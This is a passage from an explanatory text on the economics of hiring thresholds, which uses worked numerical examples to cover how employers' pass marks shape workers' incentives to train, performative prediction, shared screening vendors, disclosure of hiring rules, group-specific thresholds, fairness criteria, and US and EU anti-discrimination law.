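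A job at a firm that has invested is worth having, while a job at one that hasn't is worse than no job. The value of getting hired therefore depends on δ, the share of firms that workers believe have invested:

return to training = [F_u(s) − F_q(s)] × expected value of a job when a share δ of firms has invested

If δ is fixed, this is Coate and Loury's model with δ as the wage. But δ depends on the workers, since a firm gains more from improving its workplace when more applicants are qualified. So in equilibrium, employers' beliefs about workers and workers' beliefs about employers must both be self-confirming.

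In Craig and Fryer's worked example, workers' training costs and firms' investment costs are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each side's sign is a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear. If δ is the share of firms that workers believe have invested, the return to training is 1.75δ − 0.25 when δ is at least a quarter and 0.75δ when it is lower. The same formulas give firms' return, with the share of workers they believe are qualified in place of δ. In equilibrium, everyone invests, nobody does, or a third of each side does, but the last equilibrium is unstable. If each side starts out believing that 40 percent of the other has invested, the shares investing grow to 45 percent, then 54, and eventually 100. If they start at 30 percent, the shares fall to 27.5 percent, then 23, and eventually zero.

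Workers' pessimism is enough to keep skills low. If workers think that only a tenth of firms have invested, 7.5 percent of workers train, and in this example firms can't change that by moving the threshold. Craig and Fryer illustrate this with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Even if employers had abandoned their prejudices the day it became law, Black workers with long experience of discrimination might reasonably have gone on expecting bad treatment and decided not to train. Employers would then have found few of them qualified.

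Small groups have an additional disadvantage. A firm pays the same to adapt its workplace whatever the group's size, but it gets fewer good workers from a smaller group. In the worked example, the group is half of the workforce. If it were a tenth, firms would gain only a fifth as much from investing, and the only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which neither side invests. This applies only if the cost is fixed, as it might be for building a nursery but not for allowances paid to each employee.

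## Set the threshold with the response in mind

The employers in the last section reset their thresholds whenever the applicant pool changed. An employer who anticipates how applicants will respond commits to a single threshold instead, but she has difficulty keeping to it once they have trained.

### Two versions of the employer's problem

Write π(*s*) for the share of applicants who train when they expect a threshold of *s*. If a share π of the pool is qualified and the employer hires everyone who scores at least *s*, she earns per applicant

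V(*s*, π) = gain × π × [1 − F_q(s)] − loss × (1 − π) × [1 − F_u(s)]

A reactive employer treats π as fixed. She can settle only at a threshold *r* that is best for the pool it produces:

*r* is the value of *s* that maximises V(*s*, π(*r*))

An anticipating employer lets the qualification rate move with the threshold, and chooses

*a*, the value of *s* that maximises V(*s*, π(*s*))

At a reactive equilibrium, the threshold is already the best one for the current pool, so raising it very slightly would hardly change the employer's profit if the pool stayed the same. The effect on her profit therefore comes mainly from how the pool changes. Each additional qualified applicant raises her profit, so she gains by raising the threshold where the response curve is rising and lowering it where the curve is falling.

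Anticipating how applicants will respond can gain an employer very little. In the example with training costs spread evenly between 0 and 10.4, a reactive employer settles on a threshold of 0.52, just past the peak of the return to investing. An anticipating employer would choose 0.51. If a good hire counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, her net gain per 100 applicants would rise from 23.04 to 23.09.

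*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave these two solutions general names in computer science. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, and performatively optimal if no other rule would do better once people have responded to it. The paper proves that stable and optimal rules lie close together if small changes in the rule have small effects on people and the employer's loss function is sufficiently curved. Without such conditions they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the worst rule available.

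### A qualification rate that needs a commitment

A small change to the running example makes the two solutions differ. Suppose the skill costs the middle 40 percent of applicants 4.9 instead of 4. The job is still worth 10, and the other costs are still 2 and 8. An employer who believes that 60 percent are qualified sets a threshold of 0.40, where the return to investing is 4.8. This is less than the middle group's cost, so only 20 percent train. The belief that 60 percent are qualified is no longer self-confirming, and the only self-confirming beliefs left are 20 percent and zero.

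The return reaches 4.9 at thresholds between about 0.43 and 0.57. An employer who commits to a threshold in that range gets the 60 percent anyway.

| Threshold applicants expect and get | Share who train | Net gain per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20% | −12.0 |
| 0.42 | 20% | −10.4 |
| 0.43 | 60% | 35.9 |
| 0.45 | 60% | 35.8 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 35.0 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 4.0 |

The employer's best threshold is about 0.43, which earns her 0.36 per applicant, compared with 0.04 in the 20 percent equilibrium. Applicants also prefer it because it is far below 0.80. But if she overestimates how willing people are to train and announces 0.42, she loses money, while announcing 0.45 costs her almost nothing. An employer who is unsure about training costs should therefore set the threshold slightly above her estimate of the best one.

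Now suppose that 60 percent of applicants have trained and the employer has their scores. She can no longer change this year's pool, and her best threshold for it is 0.40. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 29 have scores between 0.40 and 0.43, and 15 of them are qualified. Hiring all 29 would gain her slightly less than the value of one good hire. If next year's applicants then expect a threshold of 0.40, only a fifth of them will train, and at that threshold she will lose 120 per 1,000 applicants instead of gaining 359. A patient employer would therefore not hire the 29, but a manager who expects to leave before next year's hiring might, especially if one of them complains that people with his score are more likely than not to be good at the job.

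The temptation is much stronger when bad hires cost little. If they cost nothing, the employer in this example would make 49 good hires per 100 applicants with a threshold of 0.43. Once applicants had trained, she could make 60 by hiring everyone. Applicants who expected her to hire everyone would not train.

### What Somerstep and colleagues prove

Somerstep and colleagues compare the two kinds of employer in Coate and Loury's model. Their first theorem covers jobs that pay well. Let δ₁ be an advantage in the chance of being hired that qualified applicants have at some threshold, and let δ₂ be a positive number below the likelihood ratio at every score. The theorem requires

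value of the job > highest training cost / δ₁

gain from a good hire > loss from a bad hire / (δ₁ × δ₂)

Every anticipating employer then has a larger qualified share than any reactive one, and earns at least 1 + δ₁ times as much. If δ₁ is 0.5 and δ₂ is 0.25, for instance, the job must be worth more than twice the highest training cost, and a good hire must bring in more than eight times what a bad one loses. The anticipating employer then earns at least 50 percent more.

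The proof limits the share of qualified applicants in a reactive employer's pool. With these numbers, if a third of the pool were qualified, even the applicant with the lowest score would be worth hiring. The employer would then hire everyone, and nobody would have a reason to train. Fewer than a third of her applicants can therefore be qualified. The anticipating employer can instead keep to a threshold at which everyone trains.

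These conditions are hard to meet. The running example fails them because the lowest scores come almost entirely from unqualified people, so no positive δ₂ exists. In the original version of the example, where the middle cost is 4, a reactive employer at the 60 percent equilibrium already uses the threshold that an anticipating employer would choose.

A second theorem extends the result on skill to low-paid jobs, again where the gain from a good hire is large relative to the loss from a bad one. It guarantees only that the anticipating employer earns no less than the other, which is true by definition. The stated conditions also seem too weak. They allow a job to pay so little that hardly anybody would train at any threshold, in which case both employers may hire nobody and end up with the same pool. The proof assumes that the gains from good hires outweigh the losses from bad ones at the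 threshold that best separates the two kinds of applicant.

Two more theorems deal with gaps between groups that have identical costs. The first assumes that the test is nearly perfect, meaning that at some threshold qualified applicants have an advantage of more than 1 − ε for a small ε. It also assumes that the employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one, and that the job is worth more than the highest training cost divided by 1 − ε. Under an anticipating employer, the groups' qualification rates then differ by less than ε. Under a reactive employer, the gap can exceed 1 − *c*, where *c* limits how fast the belief that justifies a threshold changes as the threshold moves. For the running example's test *c* is 1, so the bound is 0 and uninformative, even though that example has large gaps. The second theorem assumes that wages lie within a certain low range and that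 the employer's payoff is strongly curved in the threshold. The groups' rates are then exactly equal under an anticipating employer but can differ under a reactive one.

The equality arises because the employer in this model solves a separate problem for each of two identical groups. If the problem has one best answer, she applies it to both. In the example with a middle cost of 4.9, a reactive employer could have one group at 20 percent and the other at zero, while an anticipating employer would bring both to 60 percent. But if the middle cost is 5.2 in the second group, she can't get its middle-cost applicants to train, because no threshold produces a return above 5. Her best threshold for that group is then 0.80. A 6 percent difference in cost for some applicants therefore leads the anticipating employer to set thresholds of 0.43 for the first group and 0.80 for the second.

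### Why more skill can leave applicants worse off

Somerstep and colleagues also simulate markets in which skill comes in degrees and each improvement costs more than the last. In their simplest market, everyone hired gets the same wage, and the employer profits only from workers above a certain skill level. An anticipating employer got more workers above that level and earned more than a reactive one, but the workers' total welfare, meaning their expected wages minus what they spent on improvement, was lower.

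This can happen in the running example, even with only two levels of skill. When costs are evenly spread and the job is worth 17, a reactive employer who averages her old estimate with the new one settles at 69 percent qualified. That point is on the rising side of the response curve, so an anticipating employer is stricter.

| | Reactive employer | Anticipating employer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.31 | 0.44 |
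| Share who train | 69% | 80% |
| Share hired | 78% | 71% |
| Net gain per 100 applicants | 48 | 59 |
| Average applicant's gain after training costs | 10.7 | 8.8 |

No applicant gains from the stricter threshold. Those who never train see their chance of being hired fall from 48 to 32 percent, and those who train under either threshold see theirs fall from 91 to 81 percent. The rest start training, which raises their chance from 48 to 81 percent, but the increase is worth less to them than the training costs. Because the wage is fixed, the employer gets all the benefit of the extra skill.

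When pay is fixed, a higher threshold can't benefit any applicant who wants the job, because under the lower one she could make the same training choice and have at least as good a chance of being hired. Applicants in the example with a middle cost of 4.9 gained from commitment only because it lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.43. The same reasoning implies that the anticipating employers in the simulations with a flat wage set higher thresholds.

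In a further set of simulations, competition between employers sets wages, so pay rises with the score, and the value of hiring from one group depends on hiring from the other. Skill was again usually higher under anticipating employers, with exceptions where output had diminishing returns, but average welfare was usually lower. Anticipating employers also no longer narrowed the gap between groups, which was about as large under either kind of employer. The groups also had different training costs, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from linking the groups and how much from the costs.

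Workers may lose less in practice if other firms also pay for the skill they acquire. An employer who knows she is making applicants spend more can also share the proceeds by raising pay, which would lead more people to train.

### Who can commit

An employer has a reason to anticipate only if her threshold changes what applicants do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power over the people it judges as

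power = the largest average change in those people that any rule open to the firm could cause

They prove that ignoring people's responses, rather than anticipating them, increases a firm's loss by at most 4 × *L* × power, where *L* measures how strongly the loss depends on people's characteristics. A firm without power can therefore do no better than fit its rule to the current applicant pool.

A firm can get a lower bound on this power from any rule change whose effect it can estimate, without knowing who competes with whom. For example, an employer with many sites could raise the threshold at some of them and compare the change in applicants' skills there with the change at the others.

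As Coate and Loury argued, a small employer among many has little power of this kind. In the example with a middle cost of 4.9, if every employer uses a threshold of 0.80 and one switches to 0.50, that employer would need to make up 94 percent of the market before the middle group found training worthwhile.

Small employers also have trouble maintaining a good shared outcome. If ten equal employers all set a threshold of 0.44, the return is 4.93. If one drops to 0.40, the average return is still about 4.92, everyone keeps training, and that employer makes slightly more money. A second can do the same. When a third follows, the return falls below 4.9 and the middle 40 percent of applicants stop training. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for firms that have the same objective and share a population equally. As the number of firms grows, the result approaches a stable rule,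 whereas firms that colluded would choose the optimal one.

Competition for applicants can remove a firm's power even faster. In another of their models, two firms offer equally good positions and people choose whichever is easier to get into. Each firm undercuts the other's threshold until neither can go lower without a loss, and then neither has any power. People in this model can change only their features and not their skill, so it fits a CV screen better than a training decision. Power also depends on how much better the job is than the alternatives. A single firm that could set a personal threshold for each applicant would have the most power, because it could demand as much effort from each one as the job is worth to them.

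A large employer in a town with few other good jobs could plausibly commit to a pass mark, as could a firm that promotes from within. Either would still have to make the promise believable. It could publish the pass mark before people train and let an outside body run the test, which would at least make a later change visible.

### When many employers share a screening tool

Employers who are too small to influence applicants separately may do so together if they buy the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines one American vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The analysis uses the vendor's standard cutoff of 0.5, and 42 percent of applications scored below it, which means "do not recommend".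 Another vendor, HireVue, supplied more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 in May 2023.

Employers share a vendor much more often than they share a rule. The vendor trained its models for particular roles, using at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of success. Only 42 models served more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers, and very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. The average applicant made 1.24 applications through the platform. Still, results from different models were related. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce.

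This tool probably had little power to raise skills. The games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, which an applicant can't easily acquire for a job. A model trained to find people who resemble present staff is also reactive by design. A vendor with a widely used test of a teachable skill would have more power to raise skills, because changing its recommended pass mark could alter the return to training at many firms at once. Each client would need to follow the recommendation, though, and Bommasani and colleagues report that clients of this tool's vendor used its scores in different ways.

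Clients also have a reason to depart from a common threshold. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of people. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the best candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing while the next has a 60 percent chance. If both firms interview the best candidate, each has a 45 percent chance of making a hire, because she can accept only one offer. Either firm would do better to interview the second candidate instead. In equilibrium, a firm may interview candidates in the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second tenth.

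Baek and colleagues find that firms make far more hires when they spread out in this way than when they all pursue the same applicants, especially when there are many firms and few interviews. But a firm would need hundreds of observations to learn where competition is weaker from its own records, so the platform would have to tell it. The model treats applicants' scores as fixed. If applicants could train, they would respond to the number of interviews that each score brings across all firms, which they could not learn from any single firm's threshold.

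### Telling applicants the rule

Committing to a threshold encourages training only if applicants know about the commitment. An employer who settles on 0.43 without announcing it gets no more training from applicants than one who changes the threshold every year, unless people learn the threshold from experience. The usual argument for secrecy is that applicants would game a known rule, which matters most when the rule uses features that people can change without learning anything.

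Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, argue that disclosure can help the firm even then. They distinguish causal features, which make a worker more productive, from correlational ones, which are only associated with productivity. Once applicants learn about a correlational feature, they copy it and it stops being informative. The firm then has to rely on causal features, which gives applicants a stronger reason to improve them.

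Suppose half of 100 applicants are capable. A capable worker is worth 1 to the firm, or 2 with a certificate that teaches useful skills, and any other worker loses the firm 1.5. The job is worth 10 to every applicant. The certificate costs capable applicants 3 and the others 12. The firm notices that 80 percent of capable applicants and 20 percent of the rest belong to an online forum, and it secretly hires forum members. It gets 40 capable workers and 10 others, for a profit of 25. A certificate would raise a capable applicant's chance of the job from 80 to 100 percent, which is worth 2 to her and costs 3, so nobody takes it.

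If the firm reveals its rule, everyone joins the forum, and the firm can no longer use membership to identify capable applicants. Hiring at random would now lose money, so it hires only people with the certificate. All 50 capable applicants get the certificate, and the profit rises to 100. Both kinds of applicant are worse off. The capable ones keep 7 instead of an average of 8, and the others get nothing instead of an average of 2. The firm could have made the same profit by promising to ignore forum membership, if applicants had believed the promise. Disclosure makes the promise unnecessary because it removes the information the firm would have been tempted to use.

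Wang and colleagues find that the firm can gain from disclosing its rule under a broad range of conditions, even when the secret rule relied mostly on correlational features that people could change very easily. Applicants sometimes gain too. This counts against the common view that transparency is a concession by firms to the people they judge. Disclosure may also have effects outside the model. *From Opacity to Transparency* suggests that knowing how an algorithm judges them could make interviewees less stressed and also more inclined to put on an act.

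The law mostly doesn't require employers to disclose their hiring rule, and neither New York City's Local Law 144 nor the European Union's AI Act obliges them to publish the threshold. Local Law 144 makes employers tell candidates in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that an automated tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it covers them. The AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires employers who use one to inform the applicants it affects. These duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so employers need to check which date applies.

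Several of the newer American rules protect people who already have a job. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a California law will require employers to notify employees, from 1 July 2027, when the employers rely primarily on an automated system for employment decisions. The state disclosure laws described in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) concern layoffs. For applicants, the court case *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* may matter more. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) reports that the case is testing whether a vendor's applicant scores fall under the federal law on consumer reports. That law gives people rights to see and dispute reports about them, so a ruling against the vendor could let rejected applicants find out their scores. They could then estimate the threshold by comparing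 their scores with those of applicants who got through.

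## Choose between one threshold and separate thresholds for groups

The anticipating employer in the last section set a threshold of 0.43 for one group and 0.80 for another because their training costs differed. She could instead use one threshold for everyone. If the test works equally well in both groups, one threshold gives everyone the same return to training, so employers' beliefs about a group can no longer keep its qualification rate below that of another group with the same costs.

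In the running example, suppose two equally large groups have settled at 60 and 20 percent qualified. If the employer has to use one threshold, she faces a pool that is 40 percent qualified and sets the threshold at 0.60. The return to training is then 4.8, so 60 percent of each group trains, and she lowers the threshold to 0.40 and keeps it there. The second group rises from 20 to 60 percent because the first group's higher share raised the employer's estimate for the whole pool. But if the first group made up less than about 19 percent of applicants, switching to one threshold would make it fall to 20 percent too.

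### The rule that gets most people to train

One threshold can be best even when training costs differ between groups. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a court that wants to minimise crime and convicts people on noisy evidence. The same mathematics applies to an authority that wants as many people as possible to train, provided that scores are equally informative in both groups.

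On the response curve, the return to training peaks at the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified applicants, whatever training costs, so the authority's best threshold is the same in every group. In the running example, that threshold is 0.5, and the groups have equal error rates even though the authority did not aim for them.

An employer who hires everyone with at least an even chance of being qualified can do worse than one who uses a single threshold. Suppose the lower-cost group has the usual costs, while in the higher-cost group training costs 2 for 20 percent of people, 4.9 for another 20 percent and 8 for the rest. At a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, 60 percent of the lower-cost group and 40 percent of the higher-cost group train. An applicant then has an even chance of being qualified at a score of 0.40 in the lower-cost group and 0.60 in the higher-cost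 group, so the employer adopts those thresholds. At 0.60 the return to training is 4.8, so people with a cost of 4.9 stop training. That leaves 20 percent of the higher-cost group qualified, and the employer raises the group's threshold to 0.80. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's qualification rate helps predict who is qualified, but no applicant can control it, so using it distorts the incentive to train.

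Equal thresholds don't give equal incentives if one group is less likely to be tested. Jung and colleagues study this using the example of police who choose how many people to search in each group. In hiring, recruiters might invite only half of a group's applicants to the test and reject the rest. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5, this would cut the return to training from 5 to 2.5 and the share of the group that trains from 60 to 20 percent.

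The theorem suits a licensing body better than a firm, because a firm usually wants profit rather than the largest possible number of trained people. Jung and colleagues also recommend equal error rates as a test for regulators, who can check them without identifying the people who only just passed. In hiring, though, the regulator would still need to know which rejected applicants were qualified.

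### When equal skill produces different scores

The case for one threshold weakens when equally skilled applicants from different groups tend to get different scores. Suppose qualified applicants average 60 points and unqualified ones 40 on a test in their first language, but 50 and 30 on the same test in their second. Scores vary by luck around these averages, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. With a threshold of 50, being qualified raises the chance of getting the job by 68 percentage points for first-language applicants and 48 for second-language applicants. With a threshold of 45, the increase is 62 percentage points for both groups. With separate thresholds of 50 for first-language applicants and 40 for second-language applicants, it is 68 for both, and the error rates are also equal.

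Separate thresholds can't fully compensate for a test that is less accurate for one group. At the engineering firm, the test gave first-language applicants a return of $40,000 and second-language applicants only $20,000, because it was less accurate for them. The firm could equalise these returns only by reducing the one for first-language applicants. Jung and colleagues show that when scores are more informative in one group, the rule that gets the most people to train needn't equalise incentives, error rates or the share of hires who are qualified. Even if the maximum incentive is the same for both groups, their error rates may differ at the thresholds that produce it, for example if the luck in their scores is skewed in opposite directions.

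### Two lasting thresholds, each good for one group

A compromise such as 45 may not last if the employer keeps adjusting her rule. Liu, Wilson and colleagues, whose model of yearly retraining appeared earlier, study an employer who must use one rule even though the same score means different things in different groups. An applicant's return to training then depends on how well that rule identifies skilled people in the applicant's group.

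In the paper's simplest case, the test perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants within each group. One group gets coaching and the other doesn't. Without coaching, qualified applicants score between 40 and 100 and unqualified ones between 0 and 40. With coaching, qualified applicants score between 80 and 100 and unqualified ones between 0 and 80. Scores are evenly spread within each range. The groups are equally large, and the employer gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one. The job is worth $60,000, and training costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000 in both groups. These numbers come from an example in the paper, with scores and money rescaled.

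| Threshold | Uncoached who train | Coached who train | Good hires minus bad, per 100 applicants from each group | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for everyone | 60% | 30% | 55 | Yes |
| 57 for everyone | 43% | 43% | 57 | No |
| 80 for everyone | 20% | 60% | 67 | Yes |
| 40 for uncoached, 80 for coached | 60% | 60% | 120 | Yes |

At a threshold of 40, all qualified uncoached applicants pass and all unqualified ones fail, so training is worth the full $60,000 to the uncoached group. But half of the unqualified coached applicants pass, so training is worth only half as much to the coached group. At a threshold of 80, training is worth the full amount to the coached group, but only a third of qualified uncoached applicants pass.

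The employer keeps a threshold of either 40 or 80 because of the mix of applicants who score between the two. In this range, all the uncoached applicants are qualified and all the coached ones are unqualified. When the threshold is 40, 60 of every 100 uncoached applicants are qualified, and their scores are spread over 60 points, or one person per point. The 70 unqualified coached applicants are spread over 80 points, or 0.875 per point. Qualified applicants outnumber unqualified ones in the range, so the employer keeps hiring from it. When the threshold is 80, there are 0.33 qualified and 0.5 unqualified applicants per point, so she keeps rejecting everyone in the range.

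At 57 the two numbers are equal, and every threshold from 40 to 80 is equally profitable for that pool. She moves to 40 if the number of qualified people rises even slightly, and to 80 if it falls even slightly. She settles at a threshold of 40 if half of each group is qualified at the start, but at 80 if only 40 percent of each group is qualified.

Pay also matters. Both thresholds can last only if the job is worth between about $54,500 and $69,200. Below that range so few people train that only 80 lasts, and above it only 40 does. (The paper's proposition gives the formulas for these limits in the wrong order, but its proof has them right.)

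Liu and colleagues suggest that the threshold of 40 might be more desirable because 90 of every 200 people train, compared with 80 of every 200 at the higher threshold. The employer prefers the threshold of 80 because she makes no bad hires there. An employer who anticipated applicants' responses would also choose 80 if she had to use one threshold, so looking ahead wouldn't help the uncoached group.

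### Rules that never settle

When an employer uses several measures, a single hiring rule can put one group at a disadvantage even if the two groups are mirror images of each other. Suppose the employer scores a coding test and a reference letter, and the best way to weight them differs between groups. On a graph of the two measures, a straight line separates qualified from unqualified people in each group, but the two lines are 45 degrees apart. Liu and colleagues assume that scores follow a bell curve centred where the lines cross. If the employer uses one group's line for everyone, it misjudges a quarter of the qualified and a quarter of the unqualified people in the other group. With the same pay and costs as before, 60 percent of the favoured group and 30 percent of the other group train. With a line halfway between the two, 45 percent of each group would train.

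Any single threshold between the two groups' separate thresholds misjudges the same total share of workers, so the employer is only choosing which group has the mistakes. If missing a good worker is worse for her than hiring a bad one, she prefers to make mistakes in the group with fewer good workers. This further discourages that group from gaining skills, and she keeps the threshold where it is. A threshold halfway between the two is an equilibrium, but a small difference between the groups moves the employer away from it.

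If a bad hire is the worse mistake, the employer uses the threshold that suits the group with more unqualified people. Members of that group then train more and the other group trains less, so the next year she switches to the other group's threshold. Each group's rate keeps alternating between 60 and 30 percent. Averaging old and new estimates damped the cycles in earlier sections, but it doesn't help here because even a tiny difference between the groups makes her switch thresholds completely.

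### Higher costs in one group, and what a subsidy changes

When training costs differ between groups, there can be only one lasting outcome. In the earlier case where missing a good worker is the costlier mistake, if one group's training costs run up to $250,000 instead of $100,000, only 24 percent of that group would train even under the line that suits it best. In the lower-cost group, 30 percent train even under the line that suits it less. The lower-cost group therefore always has more qualified people, and the employer always uses the line that suits that group, so 12 percent of the higher-cost group end up training.

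Suppose a subsidy covers 40 percent of the higher-cost group's expenses, so that its members' costs range up to $150,000. Under the line that suits this group, 40 percent of its members would now train, compared with 30 percent of the other group, so this line can last too. In every equilibrium, at least 20 percent of the subsidised group trains, up from 12 percent. The other group may lose, because the share of its members who train falls from 60 to 30 percent if the line changes.

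But the subsidy alone wouldn't change the line. The employer begins with the line that favours the lower-cost group, and after the subsidy she sees rates of 20 and 60 percent, which give her no reason to switch. Someone would also have to change the rule to raise the subsidised group's rate from 20 to 40 percent.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for a single group whose test makes mistakes. If training becomes cheaper at every point of the cost distribution, a new equilibrium exists with a higher qualification rate, though retraining the decision rule may not lead there. They illustrate this with the American credit scores that Milli and colleagues also used, treating the ability to repay a loan as the skill. Lowering the average cost for Black borrowers raised their qualification rate until the average reached 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering it further reduced their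 rate, and at 0.30 the lender's separate rule for them went into a cycle. In some cases, large subsidies for this group also lowered other groups' rates. Still, these subsidies are more promising than the subsidies for raising scores that backfired in Hu and colleagues' model, because they pay for real skill.

### Separate rules can free a group or trap it

In the coaching example, separate thresholds lead 60 percent of each group to train, and the employer makes no mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if each group has a rule that perfectly separates its skilled applicants from its unskilled ones, no group has a lower qualification rate under separate rules than under a shared one. If no shared rule is perfect for everyone, at least one group has a higher rate under separate rules.

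A nearly perfect test is almost as good as a perfect one. Suppose a rule for one group misclassifies at most 2 percent of its qualified members and at most 2 percent of its unqualified members, and between 20 and 80 percent of the group is qualified at the start. With the same pay and costs, Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees that at least 54 percent of the group ends up qualified, compared with 60 percent under a perfect test.

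With a noisier test, separate thresholds can bring back the trap that a single threshold removed at the start of this section. In that trap, a group that the employer judges separately stays at 20 percent instead of reaching 60 percent.

Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in the credit data, where the scores of people who repaid and people who didn't overlap considerably. When costs were evenly spread, separate rules raised the qualification rates of White and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, all by less than 3 percentage points. The effect was much larger when costs clustered around two values. In simulations with Asian and Hispanic borrowers, one group could end up with far fewer qualified members than under a shared rule if the starting rates were very low or very high. The researchers chose those costs to produce several equilibria, so the simulations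 show that the trap is possible but not how common it is.

Before splitting a rule, an employer can check whether separate thresholds would discourage a group from training. They will if the group's own best threshold gives its members a smaller advantage from being qualified than the shared threshold does. In the running example, the shared threshold of 0.60 gives qualified applicants an advantage of 48 percentage points, while the separate threshold of 0.80 would give those in the weaker group only 32.

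### Fairness criteria that agree once people respond

An auditor might ask for equal error rates across groups and also for the same share of those who pass to be qualified in each group. Chouldechova and a team led by Kleinberg proved in the 2010s that an imperfect test can't meet both requirements if the groups' qualification rates differ. At a threshold of 0.5, the running example's test has the same error rates in every group. But if 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another are qualified, 82 percent of those who pass in the first group are qualified, compared with 43 percent in the second.

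This conflict disappears if the hiring rule makes the groups' qualification rates equal. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, ask when an employer can do that. They first prove that an employer can't do it with only one score and one threshold for each group if training costs more throughout one group. When the test works equally well in both groups, equal error rates require equal thresholds. Training then brings the same return in both groups, so fewer people train in the group where it costs more. In Coate and Loury's model, the employer can satisfy every criterion only if nobody trains.

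An employer who scores several skills has more options, provided that applicants can improve only some of them. The following example satisfies the paper's conditions. Coding, writing, memory and speed are independent of one another, contribute equally to productivity and start with the same distribution in both groups. Applicants can improve only coding and writing, and each extra point on the score is worth 1 to them.

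| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of improving a skill by *m* | *m*²/2 | *m*² |
| What the employer counts | Coding, memory, speed | Coding, writing, memory |
| What applicants improve | Coding by 1 | Coding and writing by 0.5 each |
| Rise in productivity | 1 | 1 |
| Cost to the applicant | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The higher-cost group improves each skill less but has a reason to improve two of them. Scores and productivity then have the same joint distribution in both groups, so hiring rates and error rates are equal, and a pass indicates the same expected productivity in each group. Somerstep and colleagues prove that weights with this effect exist for gaps in cost and starting skill, under assumptions that include quadratic costs and skills that follow a bell curve. With more skills, the employer has more weights to choose from. She also needs to know how people will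 respond, which is demanding.

Somerstep and colleagues present this as a way to close historical gaps without unequal treatment, but they define equal treatment by each group's results. In the example, a good writer gets credit for writing only if she is in the higher-cost group. Two people with identical marks can therefore get different decisions, which many applicants would consider unequal treatment.

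### What equal criteria could mean for pay

Penn and Patty prove that two things can always be made equal across groups, even if both costs and test accuracy differ between them: the error rates and the probability that an applicant who passes is qualified. Their method first randomises decisions to equalise the error rates, then adjusts each group's reward until the qualification rates match.

At the engineering firm, all qualified first-language applicants pass the test, as do a third of the unqualified. Among second-language applicants, five sixths of the qualified and half of the unqualified pass. To give both groups the same error rates, the firm can hire only five in six of the first-language applicants who pass and one in three of those who fail. Training now raises everyone's chance of getting the job by one third, from a half to five sixths, which is worth $20,000 at the present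 salary of $100,000.

Suppose training costs an average of $20,000 in the first-language group and $30,000 in the second-language group, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in both. Half of the first-language group trains, but only 16 percent of the second-language group does. For half of the second-language group to train, their return on training has to rise from $20,000 to $30,000, which means the job must be worth $90,000 more than the alternative, rather than $60,000 more. The firm would have to pay second-language engineers $130,000 and everyone else $100,000 for the same job.

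Both criteria now hold, and 62.5 percent of hires from each group are qualified, so the average hire produces $125,000. On average, the firm gains $25,000 on each first-language engineer and loses $5,000 on each second-language engineer. It would therefore prefer to stop hiring second-language engineers, the group the scheme was meant to help.

Keeping rewards equal can have a different drawback. As an earlier section explained, equal rewards can equalise the groups' qualification rates if their cost distributions cross at a positive cost. If they cross only at a negative cost, the rates become equal only when being qualified counts against people. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50 percent of one group and 84 percent of the other would qualify without any reward, and such a rule lowers both rates to 16 percent. Penn and Patty present their method to show what is possible and don't recommend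 it for any particular use. They note that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, as with fines that depend on income. Unequal salaries for the same work are much harder to defend.

### What the law allows

American law rules out many of these schemes when the groups are defined by race or sex. Under a ban that Congress added to the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban makes no exception for a test that understates one group's ability. Thresholds of 50 and 40 for two national-origin groups would therefore be illegal even if they made the assessment of both groups more accurate. Weighting skills differently by group would probably count as altering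 the results. The same section forbids discrimination in pay, such as the two salaries for engineers, and in admission to training programmes.

An employer who uses one threshold can still break the law. If her test disadvantages one of these groups more than others, which is called a disparate impact, the U.S. Code requires her to show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. She can also lose if someone shows that an alternative practice would meet her needs and she refuses to adopt it. So the employer in the coaching example could face a claim over her single threshold of 80, even though the law forbids her to replace it with two.

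European Union law allows some positive action, at least between men and women. The European Court of Justice's *Case C-407/98* (2000) quotes a treaty clause, now Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, that lets member states give specific advantages to help the under-represented sex pursue an occupation, or to prevent or compensate for career disadvantages.

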